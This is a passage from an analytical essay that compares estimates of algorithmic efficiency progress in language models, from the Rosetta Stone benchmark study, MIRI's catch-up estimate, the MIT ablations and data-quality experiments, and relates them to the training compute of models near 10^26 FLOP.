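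Ho et al. found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives roughly 2- to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. But Epoch AI, using updated data, puts the interval for Ho's estimate at 1.5- to 64-fold, with the same central figure.

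### When good laboratories choose their own compute

The 2024 equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that this can distort the result because a laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its methods are, perhaps in small experiments.

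If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes the gains from their methods to data, so the fitted β is too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The bias can also run the other way, if a company with excellent methods leads the market with a modest run while a weaker rival compensates with scale. Large datasets then seem to help less than they do, so the fitted β is too low and the estimated rate of progress too high.

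Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much methods vary between laboratories.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the methods fixed and vary only the scale give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study fitted about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is d/β, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute requirement would halve in about six years instead of 8.4 months, a gain of only 12% a year. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument" because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.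 The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

A rate of 12% a year is hard to reconcile with individual cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI infers a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year from this gap and from how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models. At 12% a year, five years of progress would be worth less than a doubling of compute. Some of gpt-oss-20b's advantage comes from extra inference, because it was trained to reason before answering and GPT-3 wasn't. Still, the comparison suggests selection bias doesn't explain most of the measured progress.

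Whitfill would prefer experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms. The next best option would be a natural experiment in which something changed a laboratory's compute without changing its methods.

### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the short life of tests by putting 38 of them on one scale. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

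score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(S − H)))

where S is the model's capability, H the test's difficulty, and m how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The calculation finds the values of S, H and m that best fit all the scores together. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

To separate methods from compute, Ho and colleagues estimated k only within families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. This largely avoids Whitfill's problem, because methods don't vary within a family. But only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

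The estimated rate varies widely with the model family that k comes from. It is 5-fold with k from the first Llama family, 4-fold with Llama 2, and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 rate is much higher because its k is 0.12 instead of 0.18 or 0.20, and k is in the exponent. Together, the 95% intervals run from 1- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

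They also fitted k to all models with a compute estimate, which lowered the rate to 2.7-fold (interval 1.1 to 6.5). The interval is narrower because this fit uses more models, but the estimate has a known bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Ho and colleagues got a higher rate of 9-fold (range 3 to 40) when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

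The 0.297 figure is an estimate of frontier progress. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 on this scale, so with a fixed compute budget, better methods alone would take about three and a half years to close it. The yearly gain ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 across the three families, so closing the gap could take from about two to ten years. GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4, but OpenAI could also increase compute over that time.

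As a check, Ho and colleagues drew lines through the models trained with the least compute in each of ten overlapping bands of capability. The compute needed fell 2- to 400-fold a year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10-fold. Shifting one band by a tenth of a unit of capability changed its rate from 300-fold to 10-fold. They considered the method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

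### The claim of sixtyfold progress

Aaron Scher, who led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, thinks the appendix method is better. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applied it to models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. He then fitted a separate line for each of a dozen score thresholds.

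On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted more, which came to about 60-fold a year (1.76 orders of magnitude). He forecast a smaller drop for the following year, around 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher defends the choice partly on the grounds that his thresholds use many more models than the twelve that supplied k for the main estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper. But each of his lines rests on only a few points. At a score of 45, the rate was about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3, which set the starting point for that line, used an unusually large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. Without Grok 3, the rate is still more than 3,000-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 followed Grok 4 by about a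 month and used about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. Nobody thinks algorithms improved fivefold in that month, but the method would turn that gap into an annual rate of 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

Errors in the compute estimates also distort the result. If someone badly underestimates a model's compute, that model will appear to have used the least and will determine the trend line. Scher's analysis initially gave about 200-fold, before he corrected a couple of these underestimates.

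He also compared two efficient models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, an elevenfold saving equivalent to 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length and produced about seven times as much text on the tests, so its developers had partly replaced training compute with inference compute.

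### Shah's exchange with Scher

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, at first argued that Scher's result depended mainly on two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He thought their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match with less compute, so Shah thought a separate figure for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini would be more informative.

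Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still considered the drop in the average large for removing two data points, and he preferred the median.

He still expected the method to overstate catch-up progress. Developers increasingly train models for the kinds of questions on well-known tests, and some test questions end up in the training data. Scher's index also includes tasks that involve using software tools. Almost nobody trained models for those in 2023, so the older models look weaker than they would on tests from that time. Better scores on such tasks may not mean equal gains in the skills a dangerous system needs.

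They disagreed most about reasoning models. Scher counts reasoning as algorithmic progress and says the cost of running a model is usually small compared with what a malicious user could afford. He cites a study in which language models found working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a capability when the model also needs a lot of inference. He thinks inference cost matters for tasks at the edge of what models can usefully do. For dangerous AGI, Scher's argument is stronger on the direct bar than on the research bar, which depends more on running many copies.

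Despite all this, Scher's and Shah's forecasts were close to each other. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the smallest training run to reach 65 would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 4- to 63-fold. He agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress, but warned that the quantity being forecast would overstate catch-up progress as he defined it.

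### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a much larger sample, 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fitted an equation that relates a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, to its compute, release period and developer. Including the developer removes part of the selection bias that Whitfill described, because a company's consistently better methods no longer distort the estimated effect of compute.

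Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency rose roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the total gain was 11-fold, or a little over 4-fold a year.

The compute needed to catch up to a modest score fell faster. It fell 50-fold among ten major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those falls took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they come to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. These rates differ only because of which developers Mertens and colleagues counted. The higher rate happens to match Scher's weighted average.

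They also found that compute efficiency varies enormously among models from the same company. After they adjusted for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. This is a problem for any trend line drawn through the models that needed the least compute to reach a given ability. If efficiency varies that much and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of ten equally capable models will typically need about a ninth of the compute of one picked at random. So when more companies release models of a given ability, the minimum compute falls even if methods don't improve. This could account for a good part of a 16-fold rate. A lucky developer's low-compute model is just as worrying for the spread of dangerous models, but luck of this kind won't keep reducing the compute needed at the same pace.

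Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which suggests that algorithmic progress there is slow. But their figure for the growth of compute looks too high. They say the compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for that model, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run by late 2025 was about an eighth of that. If Mertens and colleagues overestimated GPT-4.5's compute, they probably also overstated compute's share of performance.

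Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to measuring frontier progress directly. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers could reach on each of six tests with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted these limits to earlier models and checked them against later ones. The limits still held almost exactly on four of the six tests, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

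So for several skills, three years of better methods may have done little to raise the best result achievable with a fixed amount of pre-training. Some of these tests may have had little room for improvement because the best achievable scores were already close to perfect. Developers have also put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning for mathematics, which is probably more relevant to AI research than most general knowledge is.

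To model self-accelerating AI research, Tadepalli combined four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price falls 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Unadjusted prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year on various tests. Tadepalli's figure mainly concerns inference, so it supports the training estimates only indirectly, but it is a reason not to treat the unadjusted fall in prices as algorithmic progress.

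### Post-training and a best guess

None of these estimates accounts well for post-training. The 2024 study measured only pre-training, so it understates the pace of progress by leaving out the gains from teaching models to reason. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests.

More recent studies include some of these gains in the scores but usually omit the compute that produced them, which makes progress look faster than it is. If a database lists the 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train a model but omits another 10^24 used for reinforcement learning, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his sample, with Grok 4 as an exception. The error will grow as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

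Distillation causes a similar accounting problem. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute, but only because the teacher already existed. Anthony Aguirre would count the teacher's compute too, which eliminates the saving for the first model a teacher trains. Scher includes distilled models because anyone trying to catch up can use existing ones. Ho and colleagues left them out, but including them lowered their estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold. Distillation therefore doesn't seem to explain why their result is higher than the 2024 one, although some distilled models may have remained in the sample because companies don't always disclose distillation.

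In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho weighed this evidence, including his own two studies. He calls it "pretty shoddy", but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. Counting all training compute, his best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He finds this estimate slightly suspicious. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data may explain part of the gain, as may methods that help large runs more than small ones.

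The Rosetta Stone paper's 6-fold estimate is probably the most relevant figure for frontier progress. Mertens and Zhang's findings suggest the true rate is somewhat lower, while the neglected gains from post-training suggest it is higher. A range of 3- to 10-fold seems reasonable, though 2-fold and 20-fold are also consistent with the data. For catch-up progress, 10- to 20-fold fits both Scher's median and Shah's forecast. The 60-fold figure relies too much on a few steep lines to be a central estimate.

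The table shows each yearly factor r as log₁₀(r) orders of magnitude per year and as a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / ln r months.

| Estimate | What it mainly measures | Fold per year (interval or range) | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012–2019 | Catch-up | 1.7 | 0.23 | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | Field average | 2.5 (1.4–8) | 0.40 | 9 |
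| 2024 study, language models, 2012–2023 | Field average, pre-training | 2.7 (1.8–6.3; updated data 1.5–64) | 0.43 | 8.4 |
| 2024 study with Whitfill's first-pass correction | Field average, pre-training | 1.1 | 0.05 | 76 |
| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama families | Frontier | 6 (1–50) | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | Frontier, biased low | 2.7 (1.1–6.5) | 0.43 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, cheapest models | Catch-up | 10 (2–400) | 1.00 | 3.6 |
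| MIRI, median line | Catch-up | 16 | 1.21 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up | 57 | 1.76 | 2.1 |
| MIRI, Scher's forecast | Catch-up | 20 (2–200) | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | Field average | 3.5 | 0.54 | 6.7 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Mostly inference | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 0.40 | 9 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training compute | 10 (2–50) | 1.00 | 3.6 |

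## Whether efficiency gains carry over to the largest runs

The formula E = C × A(t) gives every run in a given year the same efficiency gain, whatever its size. In practice, some methods save the same share of compute in any run, while others save a larger or smaller share as runs grow. Because developers have trained larger models almost every year, a single method that works better at scale can look like a steady stream of new discoveries in the historical data. If this effect explains most of the measured progress, a 10^26 FLOP run in 2030 might be only a little better than one in 2026, but if better data explains most of it, the later run could be much more capable.

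### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT made the most direct attempt to find the causes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They set out to explain the 2024 estimate by Ho's team, which implied that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models rather than comparing published ones, put old components back one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

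Most components made little difference. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function (a simple step inside each layer) made training 17% more efficient, and a newer way of marking each token's position made it 44% more efficient. The two largest gains, each a factor of about 1.9, came from moving the step that rescales signals inside the network and from using a better optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. For mixture-of-experts designs such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimated gain was a factor of two, taken from published studies.

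The gains also overlapped. Four changes separate the team's 2017-style model from its modern one. Multiplying their individual effects gives a 3.4-fold gain, but the modern model was only 1.3 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring the changes individually to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine does worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved. Even with generous allowances for everything they hadn't tested, small improvements came to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

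### Two changes that save more at scale

The team found the missing gains when it compared two network designs at several sizes, in runs between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and must store whatever it may need later in a fixed-size memory. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can access earlier tokens directly and weight them by their relevance to the next one. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

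The advantage grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as

L − L_min = a × C^(−α)

where L_min is the loss that no model could avoid and a is a constant. In a revised version of the paper, α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. If the LSTM needs C and the transformer needs C / g to reach the same loss, then the gain g grows as

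g ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. But the 2017-style transformer's exponent, 0.089, is close to the modern transformer's, so the improvements since 2017 have hardly changed the slope.

The other large change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow about equally. With 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives roughly 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while DeepMind's gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, Kaplan's split uses barely more compute than necessary at 10^20 FLOP, about 7 times as much as necessary at 10^23, and would use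 about 130 times as much at 10^26.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier of 2025. That figure comes from a trend line through all notable models, and the largest runs used far more compute. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, they estimate a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the better split a factor of nearly 10, which together make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5.

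Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reached a similar view some months earlier. His team at the University of Chicago tested a 165-million-parameter model and found that three methods that help at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. He estimates that methods that need scale give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer uses. Researchers introduced it in 2019 on models too small to run short of memory, so its value became clear only later.

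### A larger run or a later one

If these results hold, much of the efficiency gain that seemed to come with time came from larger training runs. The research group Forethought calculated in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that if compute is held at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the gain is 155-fold rather than 21,400-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which developers can't repeat.

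Someone planning a 10^26 FLOP run today would already use a transformer and divide the budget sensibly, so only the remaining 2.5-fold gain indicates how much waiting would help. Spread over eight years, that gain is about 12% a year. At that pace, a 10^26 FLOP run would become 1.6 times as efficient in four years, compared with 81 times if efficiency tripled every year.

The same models can seem to progress quickly or not at all, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold because the developer has found nothing new.

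New methods could still greatly help a 10^26 FLOP run. If someone found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improves on the LSTM, its advantage at 10^26 FLOP would be about seven times its advantage at 10^23 FLOP, and an even larger multiple of its advantage in any small test. The compute requirement would then fall suddenly after years of little change, and the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to when that would happen.

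### Stretching the curves

The weakest part of the MIT argument is how far it extrapolates from its experiments. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, and Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, calls the step to 10^23 "heroically extrapolating". A 10^26 FLOP run is another three orders of magnitude larger. The difference between the two exponents might change with scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow it.

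The team's own checks show that a small error could change the estimate substantially. The first version of the paper put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and the revised version puts it at 3,360-fold. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moves that total to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The transformer and the better split still account for most of the gain throughout, so the claim about causes is more reliable than the estimated totals.

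Another objection is that the experiments covered too few methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), Steven Byrnes largely accepts the MIT account and estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought perhaps a 10-fold efficiency gain beyond that from the transformer. One commenter replied that the MIT team had tested six of more than forty innovations, and that Muon, a newer optimiser, alone gave about a twofold gain. Gundlach answered that Muon, longer context and reinforcement learning were important, but that his paper only tried to explain progress from 2012 to 2023.

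That reply limits how far the paper's findings apply to the present. Language-model developers had adopted the transformer well before 2023, and had known since 2022 how to better split compute between model size and data. Neither change can explain the roughly 6-fold annual progress that Ho's benchmark study found among models that were nearly all transformers, or the 3.5-fold progress that Mertens and colleagues found from late 2022 to early 2025. Some newer methods may also favour large runs. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Both gains are well above the MIT team's twofold figure, and both studies found that the gain kept growing with compute.

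Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably also needs scale. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce anything, and small models improve less before they level off. But models were already large enough by 2024, when developers made the method work. A developer with a fixed budget of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have gained a great deal between 2023 and 2025. This is the clearest recent evidence that progress without more compute is not negligible.

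### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, released two years earlier. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and questions like those on standard tests.

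Qwen3 was also trained on more data, so part of its lead comes simply from more compute. Millidge presents his view as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, but he does point out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. AI companies also pay for practice environments, such as copies of Amazon's or Airbnb's website, where a model can attempt tasks and learn from the results.

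Millidge suggested testing his claim by pairing old and new training methods with old and new data at the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran such an experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with the different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured ability with ten fairly easy tests, because loss isn't comparable between models that learned from different data. The MIT team measured loss on one fixed dataset, so it had little chance of detecting gains from better data.

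Separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but a model with both the newest recipe and the newest data improved only about 15-fold in all. That is 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual threefold annual rate. Patel and Han expect some gains to appear only in larger runs. Their text collections were mostly filtered versions of the same web pages, and they didn't test synthetic data or expert-written material.

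It's unclear how much of the 12-fold gain a 10^26 FLOP run would get. Filtering helps a small model because its capacity is limited and poor text crowds out useful text, but a large model can absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a very large run, which then has to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all. If so, better filtering reduces the compute needed for a weak model more than it reduces the compute needed for dangerous AGI.

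Synthetic data and practice environments look more promising for large runs because developers can make more of them. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. However, these gains may be narrow if companies mostly buy examples of the skills they test.

Millidge expected AGI somewhat later because current systems need so much custom data, which a system that could learn as well as a human wouldn't need. His argument is weaker for the research bar, because a computer can check the results of programming and small machine-learning experiments, so AI companies can build practice environments for much of their own work. They have less reason to build environments for the other skills a system would need to cause a catastrophe.

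### Learning from a larger model

Distillation can save more compute than any filter. If a student needed only 3% of its teacher's training compute, as DistilBERT did, a 10^26 FLOP run could reproduce most of what a model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP could do. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds at that size, and what little the student fails to learn might include the hardest skills.

Distillation's compute savings help more with matching existing capabilities than with exceeding them, because a student model learns to imitate answers that its teacher can already give. Later reinforcement learning may make the student better than its teacher, but that training requires additional compute.

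One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation gives a single large gain when people first use it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a student model of fixed size keeps improving if it learns from a better teacher model each year. This holds for developers reproducing known capabilities, as long as others keep training better teachers. If every run stopped at 10^26 FLOP, this source of progress would weaken once developers had trained the best teachers that budget allowed.

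A company can also distil its own models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. A company could train a very large model, find it too expensive to sell, and use it to train a 10^26 FLOP model that performs almost as well. The smaller model would seem to show that training methods had become more efficient, but the company would have needed the larger run first.

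### How little compute an invention takes

If large runs get the biggest gains, only large laboratories might be able to find them. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett, who centred the requirement on 10^32 FLOP) examined this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute and hardware used in the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

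The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A 10^26 FLOP run uses 2.5 million times as much. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible total compute, often because the researchers had found a faster way to do the same mathematics and didn't need to train a full model to check it. Some of these still required many chips at once. For example, the experiments behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about as fast as fifty H100s.

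Peter Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute limit. About half would have needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

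His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models, which can take a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. But researchers under a strict compute limit would waste less and might choose different problems. The total compute used in experiments for each innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^26.

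This evidence is about inventing methods, whereas the MIT results measure how much a method helps once someone uses it. A team with eight chips might discover the next transformer but gain little from it until somebody trains a large model. Forethought therefore argues that a hard cap on run size would work better than the threefold rate suggests, and that governments would have less need to restrict research. This argument is more convincing for MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP than for a limit of 10^26, because a 10^26 run is already large enough to benefit from most methods known to depend on scale.

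### A run held at 10^26 FLOP

The possible causes lead to very different forecasts for a developer who keeps the budget at 10^26 FLOP and waits four years.

| Cause of progress | Efficiency gain after four years at 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Small improvements that work at any size, at the pace left over in the MIT results | 1.6-fold |
| Scale-dependent methods already in use | None |
| A new scale-dependent method | A sudden gain, probably larger than small tests suggest, at an unknown date |
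| Better data, at the pace Patel and Han measured | 5-fold, or less if filtering helps large models less |
| Distillation from a larger model | Little for a new capability; perhaps 30-fold for repeating one |
| Any cause, if efficiency triples every year | 81-fold |

A 10^26 FLOP run would need a hundredfold efficiency gain to meet a compute requirement of 10^28 FLOP. At the 1.57-fold annual pace that Patel and Han found for recipes and data together, that would take about ten years instead of a little over four. Their experiment left out synthetic data and all post-training, where developers have recently made the most effort, so ten years is probably too long. But the wait would be much shorter only if gains from those two areas continue at a fixed budget and extend to the skills that dangerous AGI needs, or if someone finds another method as important as the transformer.

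## What models trained at about this scale have shown

Companies have now trained several models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the capabilities of those models are more direct evidence than any forecast. But developers rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders don't know how much was used for the closed 2026 models that produced the most alarming results. The models with good compute estimates are older and have produced less alarming results.

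### How much compute the models used

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, whose list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to the middle of 2025. Training compute can be estimated well from a model's parameters and training tokens, using the 6ND rule, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When developers disclose too little for either method, Epoch AI fits a curve of test scores against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error reached a factor of 5. A model estimated this way at 10^26 FLOP could therefore have used 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26.

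Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because extra inference raises their scores. That excludes the leading models of 2026.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens; high precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and company statements; high precision |
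| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision; probably too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Assumed increase over Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 10^26 or less | Comparisons with Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | Unknown | Not on Epoch AI's list |

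Grok 4's training compute is less certain than Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours and spent $490 million. At a useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, that comes to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would need to average 56% of their peak speed, which is high for pre-training and very high for reinforcement learning. Both totals are well above 10^26.

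The list's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is probably too low. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow takes it as known that OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training and hadn't yet worked out how to scale it up productively. Elsewhere, Epoch AI has put GPT-5 at about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Both of Epoch AI's claims can be true only if GPT-4.5 used more than the listed figure.

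GPT-5 may therefore be the best public example of what a leading developer could do with roughly 10^26 FLOP in 2025. It scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Grok 4, which used more training compute, scored 147.4. The difference could be small, since Grok 4's uncertainty interval runs from 144.6 to just under 150. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that xAI lacked some of its rivals' better methods. If so, the fact that Grok 4 wasn't dangerous is weaker evidence about what a rival could produce with the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

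For 2026 there are only projections. A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run and puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. In 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Extrapolating the trend, it also projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model on at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, which suggests that reaching that level was uncertain. Without disclosure from the companies, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra is a 10^26 or a 10^27 FLOP run.

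If Astra used 10^27 FLOP and still can't cause a catastrophe, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and the same methods almost certainly can't either. But a model trained with a tenth of Astra's compute might not have any dangerous abilities that Astra turns out to have.

### Open models from smaller runs

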